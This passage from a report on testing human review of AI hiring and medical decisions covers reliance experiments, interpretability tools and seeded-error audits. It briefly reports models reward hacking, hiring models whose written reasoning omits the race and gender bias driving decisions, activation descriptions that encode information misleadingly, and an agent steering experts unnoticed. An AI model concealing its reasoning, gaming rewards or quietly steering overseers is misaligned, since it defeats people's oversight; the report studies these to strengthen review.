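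*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a larger trial with more favourable results. In it, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans. They worked without AI, with its predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. When the AI was right and its predictions came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A clinician who is right 80% of the time without AI would then be right 88% of the time. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the annotations from that of the predictions, and it leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

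Clinicians in this trial lost more accuracy by rejecting correct predictions than by accepting wrong ones. This may partly reflect the design, since the AI was right in 80% of cases, which gave clinicians four times as many chances to reject a correct prediction as to accept a wrong one. Hospitals should still care about wrongly rejected predictions because they harm patients, but the 20% of cases where the AI was wrong matter more for a reviewer whose job is to find the model's errors.

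Some studies include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy from an experiment in which all the advice was correct. In such an experiment, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people distinguished right advice from wrong. The interventions improved this ability in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. The studies tried several kinds of intervention, so these counts don't show the effect of feature explanations alone. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies.

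### Whether reviewers open the explanations

Most experiments show participants the explanation automatically, but a reviewer at work may have to click to see it. The economist Alex Chan tested whether people would do so. Participants acted as loan officers for an American lender and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real $10,000 loan. An AI had rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

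Pay affected these choices. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the predictions but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially after learning that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness auditing, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with neutral pay. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, so participants seem to have been avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

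Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, reports that participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. The AI's recommendation would have made the lender more money, so these overrides were not corrections of bad forecasts. They resemble the case of the woman without a licence in Section 3, where the model may reach the outcome the employer wants on an unlawful basis. A feature explanation can reveal that basis, but a reviewer with a financial interest in the outcome may prefer not to look at the explanation.

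Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. Participants stated how much they would pay for an explanation revealing whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those two years on a full-time professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. The explanation should have become more valuable, because participants now had good reason to distrust the label if it was based on the gap. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when someone had guided them through this reasoning.

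The warehouse reviewer faces the same problem when the applicant's letter about the stockroom arrives. The letter removes the main reason for the rejection if the model rejected the applicant for the gap, but changes little if it rejected her for her software experience. The reviewer therefore has more reason to look at the feature explanation after reading the letter, but judging by Chan's participants, she may feel she no longer needs it.

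### Probes and extracted features

Interpretability tools work from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a file. The simplest tool is a probe, which tests for one concept. To build a probe for the applicant's sex, researchers could collect activations from 500 men's CVs and 500 women's, then train a classifier to tell them apart. It usually has the form

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

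where *h* is the activation, *w* is a direction that separates the two groups and *b* is a constant. A high score means that the activation resembles those from women's CVs. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a different purpose, detecting when a model is cheating on a task to earn a reward.

Researchers check a probe on labelled examples held out from training. It can pass this check and still have learned the wrong concept. If most of the women in the training and test CVs were nurses, a probe meant to detect gender might detect nursing instead. Testing it on CVs from other occupations would reveal the mistake.

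A probe that correctly detects a concept doesn't show that the concept affected the decision. A model that reads "Mrs" will probably represent the applicant as a woman whether or not it treats women differently. The probe would give a high score for nearly every woman's file, so a high score would be no more common among wrong rejections of women than among right ones (a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the terms of Section 3). To show that the concept affects the decision, researchers have to change the concept's activation and see whether the decision changes.

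Probes can only find what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation by learning a large dictionary of directions, called features, from many activations. It expresses each activation as a weighted sum of a few features, such as 3.1 times one plus 0.8 times another. A person or another model then reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "career interruption".

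Researchers can check how closely the sum matches the original activation, whether the label predicts which new passages will activate the entry, and whether strengthening the entry changes the model's output. The label is the easiest part to get wrong. An entry called "career interruption" might respond to any two dates that are far apart, including the start and end of a long job. The dictionary can also lack an entry for something the model represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions both difficulties.

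The dictionary may not be necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead used a model's individual neurons, which need no further training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

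### Turning activations into text

Of all these tools, a natural language autoencoder is the easiest for a reviewer to read, because its output is prose. As Section 1 explained, one copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another copy rebuilds the activation from the description. Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation) / (error of always guessing the average activation),

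where both errors are mean squared distances. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues encourage readable prose by first training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. They also test the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, adjusted related words, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model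 switched to a rhyme that fitted the mouse about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that affected what the model wrote, although the edit often failed.

Other statements in these descriptions are false. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring words. But a reviewer of a job application often needs the details, such as which date the model misread.

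The same post shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee truthful descriptions. Its researchers trained an autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, 99.3% of the autoencoder's claims were still implausible, yet its FVE was 0.68, against 0.70 for an autoencoder trained in the normal way. The normal autoencoder also made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

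One possible reason is that false statements can work as a code. If the first copy always mentions Portuguese fishing villages when the text is about Latin American textiles, the second copy can learn what the villages stand for, but a human reader will be misinformed. Another is that a few true words, especially the last word of the text, carry most of the information the second copy needs. The experiment used a small, older model and fewer training documents than Anthropic did, so the problem is probably less severe in the best tools.

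Other researchers have also found that a description can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Slava Chalnev, whose tool picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the two copies could communicate, and simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also increases unsupported details. Chen's alternative method kept the gain and limited that increase.

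The model that writes the description may also add its own knowledge, a possibility that *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigates. The invented output in Section 1 read "Applicant is probably a mother returning to work". The screening model may have made that assumption, or the copy that wrote the description may have guessed it from the gap in the CV. The reviewer can't determine which from the applicant's file, because either model could have made that guess from the CV.

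### Bias in hiring models and an internal edit

Karvonen and Marks provide the most complete example of using access to a model's internals to find and correct something its written reasoning had left out. They took 111 real information technology résumés and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. They then asked commercial and open models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

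With little other context, the instructions seemed to work, and the open models' interview rates differed by about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the commercial models' bias, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

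Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page was the cause, but deleting it made little difference. The open models also inferred race from an applicant's college, so removing names from applications would not have prevented racial bias. They preferred applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, to those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

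Neither a keyword search nor a reading by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. In one pair, Claude 4 Sonnet assessed the same military and government career under two names. It treated Tamika Williams's skills as transferable and recommended an interview. It rejected Todd Baker for lacking experience at modern technology companies. A reviewer who saw only Baker's file would have found that reason sensible.

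Karvonen and Marks could edit the open models' activations to remove the influence of race and gender. They ran each model on short synthetic scenarios from another study and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between, say, the White and Black averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction *u*. They then found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

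*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the White average lies at 4 along this direction and the Black average at −2, so the midpoint is 1. Activations at 3.5 and −1.5 both move to 1, while everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every word and in every layer of the model.

The edit reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1 point. It also reduced the bias based on college, even though the directions came from a separate dataset. Because removing the information changed the decisions, this is much stronger evidence than a probe's score that the model used it.

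The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In settings with little bias, the share of applicants each model accepted changed by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic setting, however, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to the correction of bias, but that can hardly explain the whole increase. Even if the model had a 12-point gap for race and another for gender, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would increase the average by only about 12 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to check that it still applied the intended standard.

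The study covered only two racial groups, two genders and one occupation, and its scenarios typically lacked a detailed job description. Its models are also old. An employer who rents a commercial model can't make the edit, though the vendor could. The edit would not show whether Todd Baker deserved an interview. If the edit reversed his rejection, the reviewer would know that race or gender had mattered and that someone should decide his application again. A paired test with a different name could show the same thing, but the edit may also cover cues that a tester would not think to change, such as a college.

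### Auditing a system and deciding a case

Anthropic built its autoencoders for specialists who investigate a whole model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers wanted to know why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers treated the descriptions as a clue and had other evidence to check them against.

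Interest in such tools is growing partly because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In this December update, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from explaining neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Translating activations into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its production models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

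An imperfect tool can be good enough for an auditor but of little use to a caseworker. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of the rejections that an applicant's religion influenced and 10% of those it did not. Religion influenced 100 of the logistics company's 2,000 rejections, so the monitor flags 60 of those 100 and 190 of the other 1,900, or 250 in total. The chance that religion influenced any one flagged rejection is therefore 60 in 250, or 24%. That justifies a caseworker rerunning the application without the reference to religion, but it doesn't show that the rejection was wrong.

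An auditor who sees all 2,000 files can conclude much more than the caseworker, who doesn't see the total number of flags and usually doesn't know the false alarm rate. An auditor who knows that the rate is 10% would expect about 200 flags if religion had no influence, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than about 27 by chance. A total of 250 is therefore strong evidence of a problem, which the auditor can then confirm by running paired tests on the flagged files.

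None of the interpretability studies described here gave these outputs to people deciding individual cases, so they do not show whether the outputs would help caseworkers catch more errors. The experiments on written rationales in Section 6 give some reason for caution, since readers often followed fluent text without checking it. A description such as "Applicant is probably a mother returning to work" would be especially hard to ignore, because it seems to show that the model was biased. A caseworker might overturn a sound rejection after reading it, or uphold a biased one because the description of that file happened to mention only warehouse software.

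## Setting up the review and testing that it works

A company that sets up a human review has to decide which cases go to a reviewer, what the reviewer sees and in what order, and how much time and authority the reviewer gets. Experiments offer some guidance on each choice, but a design that worked on quiz questions may fail on job applications. So the company also needs to test its own reviewers, which it can do by giving them decisions it already knows to be wrong.

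### Which cases go to a person

The logistics company could have someone read all 2,000 rejections for five minutes each, or spend the same 170 hours on the 500 rejections closest to the pass mark, at 20 minutes each. Suppose those 500 include 120 of the 200 wrong rejections. Then

overall catch rate = share of wrong rejections that reach the reviewer × share of those that she overrules,

so it can't exceed 60%. If she would have caught 80 errors by reading everything quickly, she now has to catch two thirds of the errors in the smaller pile just to match that. The smaller pile has another advantage, though. It contains only 380 right rejections instead of 1,800, so she has far fewer chances to reverse one by mistake.

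A company that reviews only close cases can miss the model's high-confidence errors. The applicant whose six years in planning became six months scored 41 against a pass mark of 55, which might put her well outside the 500. The company should therefore also review everyone who appeals and a random sample of the cases that weren't close. The sample also lets the company estimate how many wrong rejections it would miss by reviewing only close cases.

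It is better to select cases for review based on where the model is known to fail. According to a summary of their research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon favour models that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. If the logistics company finds that its model often misreads overlapping job dates, it can send every rejected applicant with overlapping dates to a reviewer, whatever the score.

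### What the reviewer has to read

Reviewers in Section 4 did best when they had information that did not come from the model. For the warehouse job, that means the original CV and cover letter, the advertisement, the data the model received and, on appeal, the applicant's own account. But people don't always open the documents they have.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied when people look at the evidence behind an AI system's prediction. They asked 208 online participants to check eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the system predicted whether it was true and stated how certain it was. Participants could open the two documents behind the prediction, then either use the prediction or ask for more research. Half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants also read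 an explanation of the prediction, others read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a control group read only a restatement of the prediction.

Participants used 73% of the right predictions and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They reported relying on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source. These results offer some support for giving reviewers evidence rather than explanations, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Asking for more research is also an easier way to disagree than overruling a decision.

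The documents' position on the screen seems to have mattered, since participants could open them with one click and without leaving the page. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. Explanations reduced this reading, with 83% of the control group opening everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. A reviewer with a rationale may likewise feel she has read enough of the CV.

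The wording of the question may matter too. In early trial sessions, Warren and colleagues set no time limit and asked whether each claim was true or false. Participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked whether to use the AI's prediction. This observation comes from only three people, but the wording is easy to change, so a company that wants an independent check should ask "Does this applicant meet our standard?" rather than "Do you accept the model's decision?"

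### Whether the reviewer judges first

Even experts find it hard to ignore a recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

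Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this, and its best-known test was fairly successful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI sometimes misidentified the ingredients. Two groups saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a note when the AI was uncertain, and another group had no AI. The remaining groups each had a form of cognitive forcing:

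- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button;
- they made their own choice first and could then change it;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

Together, these three groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than the groups that saw everything at once, but they still followed some in cases they would have got right without help. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its review software based on staff preference may choose the least effective version. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy demanding mental work, which suggests that they won't be enough for a reviewer who has stopped caring.

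In their heart-sound experiment (Section 4), Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit from making participants answer first. The conflict with Buçinca and colleagues' result may come from what participants were shown. Buçinca and colleagues always showed an explanation with the suggestion, and expected forcing to work by making people think about the explanation. The heart-sound participants saw only a one-word classification, so when the AI disagreed with them they had nothing to examine and could only decide whether to believe the AI or themselves. If this is right, forcing will help most when reviewers have something to check after giving their own answer. But the two experiments also differed in task, participants and the advertised accuracy of the AI.

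However, judging first may make a model's good suggestions less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved physicians' accuracy if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. This is a reason to show suggestions early if a hospital's model is very accurate. When the purpose of the review is to catch the model's mistakes, the same finding tends to support judging first, since physicians who are slow to accept good advice will presumably also be slow to accept bad advice.

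A registered randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-5.1 takes a lighter approach. All the physicians evaluate six written cases with the model's recommendations, some of which are wrong. One group also gets two nudges, a reminder of the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded signal of confidence in each recommendation. A registered plan can't show whether the nudges work, and the accuracy reminder could backfire. In the heart-sound experiment, an advertised accuracy of 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. The colour signal seems more promising because it varies from case to case, but it can only help if it tends to show lower confidence when the recommendation is wrong.

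A company can also bar the reviewer from changing her first judgment. She reads the warehouse application without seeing the model's decision and records "interview". The software then shows her that the model rejected the applicant, and passes the file to a second reviewer who has seen neither judgment. The first reviewer therefore has no chance to abandon a right answer, as participants in the heart-sound experiment did. Each disagreement requires one extra reading, which the company could avoid by interviewing the applicant.

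### Which explanation to show

The safest time to show an explanation is after the reviewer has recorded her own judgment. The results in Section 6 support using explanations she can check, such as "Planning experience: six months (CV, page 1)". Another option is to show arguments for and against the decision, but reviewers who saw these made many needless reversals.

Placing the explanation beside the original document also helps. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants noticed mistakes in the AI's logic because its explanation did not match the evidence. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. The correlations were small, but they suggest that the people who use explanations most are the least inclined to question them. Showing the document before the explanation makes it harder for a trusting reviewer to skip the document.

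### Time, authority and protection

Experience protects reviewers to some extent, as the mammogram experiment showed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a related result from 20 professionals who worked on a data-science hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less of the assessment. The study was small, and its participants were producing work rather than reviewing decisions about people. Even so, a company that ranks its reviewers by files per hour should expect some of its best reviewers to rank last.

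The reviewer also needs the power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed review can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A reviewer at the logistics company would be in that position if she could only advise the hiring manager to reconsider, so she should be able to send the applicant to an interview herself. Overruling should also take no more work than confirming, so both should require the same short note. If she can confirm with one click but must write a page to overrule, the extra work gives her a reason to confirm. This advice about effort is common sense rather than an experimental finding.

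Reviewers must be protected when they overrule the model and turn out to be wrong. In Section 3, the company treated a wrong rejection as three times as bad as a needless interview, so its reviewer should overrule whenever the chance that a rejection is wrong exceeds 25%. Among applicants just above that threshold, nearly three in four of her overrides will lead to a needless interview. A manager who judged her by how many of her overrides turned out well would be punishing her for following the company's rule.

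### Paying people to look for rare errors

Bastani and Cachon argue that improving a model makes it more expensive to keep reviewers alert. As errors become rarer, a reviewer must put the same effort into reading files that are almost always fine, and her employer finds it harder to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything.

A simplified calculation shows why the cost rises. Let *c* be the value of the effort it takes to read a file properly, and let *e* be the chance that the rejection is wrong. The company can't watch the reviewer read, so it pays her *w* per file and withholds the payment if she has approved a wrong rejection. If she reads the file and catches any error, she gains *w* − *c*. If she approves it unread, she gains *w* with probability 1 − *e*. Reading pays only if

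*w* − *c* ≥ (1 − *e*)*w*, or *w* ≥ *c*/*e*.

If the effort is worth €2 and 10% of rejections are wrong, the company has to pay €20 a file. If only 1% are wrong, it has to pay €200 for the same effort. These figures assume that the company discovers every mistaken approval, but in hiring it discovers almost none. If it discovered one in ten, each payment would have to be ten times larger.

According to the Wharton summary, a rational company might respond by delaying the better model, relying on the model alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable model that keeps people engaged. Many reviewers read carefully without such payments, out of professional pride or concern for the applicants. But Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms alone can sustain attention when a model rarely fails, and the experiments in Section 4 give little reason to disagree.

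Seeded errors partly solve this problem, because the company knows the right answer to them. If 5% of the files carry a seeded error, the company will catch a reviewer who approves files unread at least 5% of the time. In the calculation above, €40 a file is then enough, no matter how rare the model's own errors are or how seldom they are discovered. Airports similarly add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Seeding also gives reviewers feedback about what they missed, which the ordinary queue never does.

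The incentive works only if reviewers can't recognise the seeded files. It also has to apply to mistakes in both directions, since a reviewer who loses money only for missed errors can protect herself by overruling everything. The company therefore needs to seed correct rejections as well.

### Why written reasons are weak proof of independence

An experiment from October 2026 casts doubt on whether a reviewer's written reasons show that she made up her own mind. Many companies would rather keep such reasons as proof that their review is real, since a sensible paragraph in the reviewer's own words looks as though it reflects her own judgment.

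For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), describes the assumption behind it. People expect that an expert who delegates work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. Each participant spent about an hour with Anthropic's Claude Code agent, analysing synthetic data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

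The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, without falsifying data. Participants did not know the agent had an assigned side.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% by chance. If we assume that nobody deliberately chose the opposite of what the agent favoured, the coin settled about 72% of the decisions. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's side by luck:

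72% + ½ × 28% = 86%.

Yet when participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they were not hiding much. But a participant who gave a good reason for choosing one productivity measure would probably have given an equally good reason for choosing the other if the coin had landed differently.

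Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that participants who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. This is another argument for making a reviewer's first judgment binding. Usually, however, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

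The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less certain. Its assigned side on that question moved participants by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the sides it had taken on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. For a reviewer, the equivalent earlier decisions might be whether a gap counts as a weakness and whether older software experience is transferable. If the model settles these questions, the reviewer's final approval adds little.

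The 86% may not carry over directly to a personnel department. Both options were defensible, so participants who followed the agent made no mistake. Participants knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and the researchers had told the agent to argue for one side. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Agents can favor some options without being told to, though. An agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so a company that uses one model for every case may get recommendations that favor the same options every time.

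Written reasons still have some uses. A reason that misstates the file shows that the reviewer did not read it properly, and a reason recorded before she saw the model's decision is much better evidence of independence than one written afterwards. The company can also run its own version of the experiment by showing some reviewers "reject" and others "interview" for the same borderline applicants, without acting on the results. If reviewers pass 80% of the applicants when the screen displays "interview" and 30% when it displays "reject", the display accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points, whatever reasons they wrote.

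### How to run the test

Borderline cases show whether reviewers follow the model, but measuring how often they catch its errors requires cases with known answers. A company can test its review as follows.

1. Experienced recruiters who have not seen the model's decisions judge a random sample of rejected applicants against the company's standard. If two of them independently agree that an applicant should have passed, the rejection goes into the test as a wrong one.
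2. They select a larger number of right rejections in the same way.
3. The company removes identifying details and mixes the files into the normal queue over several weeks. Each file arrives with the model's real output, in the usual format.
4. Reviewers know that a test is going on but not which files belong to it. The company intercepts these files before any letter goes out.
5. The company counts how many wrong and right rejections the reviewers overrule.
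6. Other reviewers judge the same files without seeing the model's decisions.
7. The company repeats the test with new files, and does so whenever it changes the model, the reviewers or the design.

Finding the wrong rejections is the slow part. If 10% of rejections are wrong, the recruiters have to read about 600 to find 60, and if 1% are wrong, they have to read 6,000. A company with a good model will therefore have to create some wrong rejections. It could take an applicant the model rightly passed, corrupt the model's copy of the CV so that six years become six months, and keep the file if the model then rejects it. The rejection and any rationale are then genuine, and the mistake resembles one the software might make. Simply changing an excellent applicant's decision to "reject" would be too obvious to be a useful test.

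The mix of files also affects the result. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a reviewer who saw errors that often might become unusually suspicious. Adding 60 wrong and 120 right rejections to the logistics company's 2,000 raises the share of wrong ones only from 10% to about 12%. If the model were wrong in only 1% of rejections, the same files would raise the share to almost 4%. Reviewers might then be more alert during the test than after it, which is a reason to keep seeding a few files permanently.

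Asking reviewers how much they trust the model can't replace this test. Raees and Papangelis warn that neither trust ratings nor agreement rates show whether people rely on a system appropriately. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, which the catch rate measures, and under-reliance as rejecting right advice, which the false override rate measures. Most of the studies they reviewed had participants answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. A company whose reviewers judge first can also record both answers and use the first to measure how well reviewers perform alone.

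The test contains only errors that the recruiters recognised or thought to create. If the model rejects some applicants because of their religion and the recruiters find nothing wrong with those rejections, the files will enter the test as correct decisions. The company still needs the paired tests from Section 3 for such cases.

### A worked example

Suppose the reviewers overrule 24 of the 60 wrong rejections, a catch rate of 40%. With only 60 files, that rate is uncertain. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. Applied to the 200 wrong rejections in the logistics company's queue, the best estimate is that 80 applicants get the interview they should have had, with an interval of 57 to 105, and 120 do not.

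The reviewers also overrule 6 of the 120 correct rejections, or 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 10%. At that rate, the 1,800 correct rejections would lead to about 90 needless interviews. The table compares these reviewers with the group that judged the same files alone, and with the model. The last column subtracts the needless interviews from three times the number of rescues, because the company values a rescue at three interviews.

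| | Catch rate | False override rate | *d*′ | Applicants rescued | Needless interviews | Net benefit, in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who see the model's decision | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 80 | 90 | 150 |
| Reviewers alone | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 140 | 360 | 60 |
| Model alone | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing the model's decision makes the reviewers stricter but doesn't change their sensitivity, so the first column isn't evidence that their judgment got worse. At the value this company places on a rescue relative to an interview, the stricter reviewers do more good. They outperform both the reviewers alone and the model alone, which Gaube and colleagues describe as the most demanding form of effective oversight. If a rescue were worth ten interviews, the reviewers alone would be the better choice, with a net benefit of 1,040 against 710. If the reviewers alone had caught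 70% with a false override rate of 5%, the company should hide the model's decision whatever a rescue is worth.

A pooled rate can hide large differences between reviewers. One reviewer might have made 18 of the 24 catches, out of 20 files, while two others made 3 each, also out of 20. Even with so few files, the interval for the first reviewer (70% to 97%) does not overlap the interval for either of the others (5% to 36%). An applicant's chances would then depend mainly on who reviewed her file. The interval for the whole group would also be too narrow to predict how newly hired reviewers would do.

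Sixty files are too few to detect modest improvements. If the company gives reviewers more time and they catch 33 of 60 in the next round, chance could still explain the rise from 40% to 55%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many wrong rejections. A company can reach that number by seeding a few every week, provided it doesn't change the model or the procedure in the meantime.

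### When to redesign and when to withdraw the claim

The company should decide what counts as an acceptable result before it runs the test, because almost any number can seem acceptable afterwards. No law covered in Section 2 sets a minimum catch rate. Suppose the company requires its reviewers to catch at least half of the wrong rejections and to do more good than harm, measured by the values the company assigns to each outcome.

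A catch rate of 40% probably fails the first requirement, although the interval includes 50%. The company should change the design and test again with more files. If reviewers had caught only 15 of 60, the whole interval (16% to 37%) would be below 50%, and the company would know without more data that the design had to change. The comparison with people alone suggests what to change. If reviewers do much better without the model's decision, they should make their own judgment before seeing it, or never see it. If they do badly either way, hiding the decision won't help, and they probably need more time, better documents or more hiring experience.

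Now suppose the reviewers overrule 4 of the 60 wrong rejections and 6 of the 120 right ones. Those rates, 7% and 5%, are too close to show that the reviewers can tell wrong rejections from right ones. A lottery that sent one rejected applicant in twenty to an interview might do as well for less money. The company should then stop telling applicants that a person has reviewed their applications, without waiting for a redesign. It should also stop if its reviewers can tell the cases apart a little but remain far below the minimum it set after repeated redesigns.

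In the EU, a company that withdraws the claim would have to treat its rejections as solely automated and meet one of the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR, described in Section 2. If that means offering human intervention to applicants who ask for it, the people who intervene should have to pass the same kind of test. If none of the conditions applies, the company can't let the model reject applicants, and a person has to decide the applications instead.
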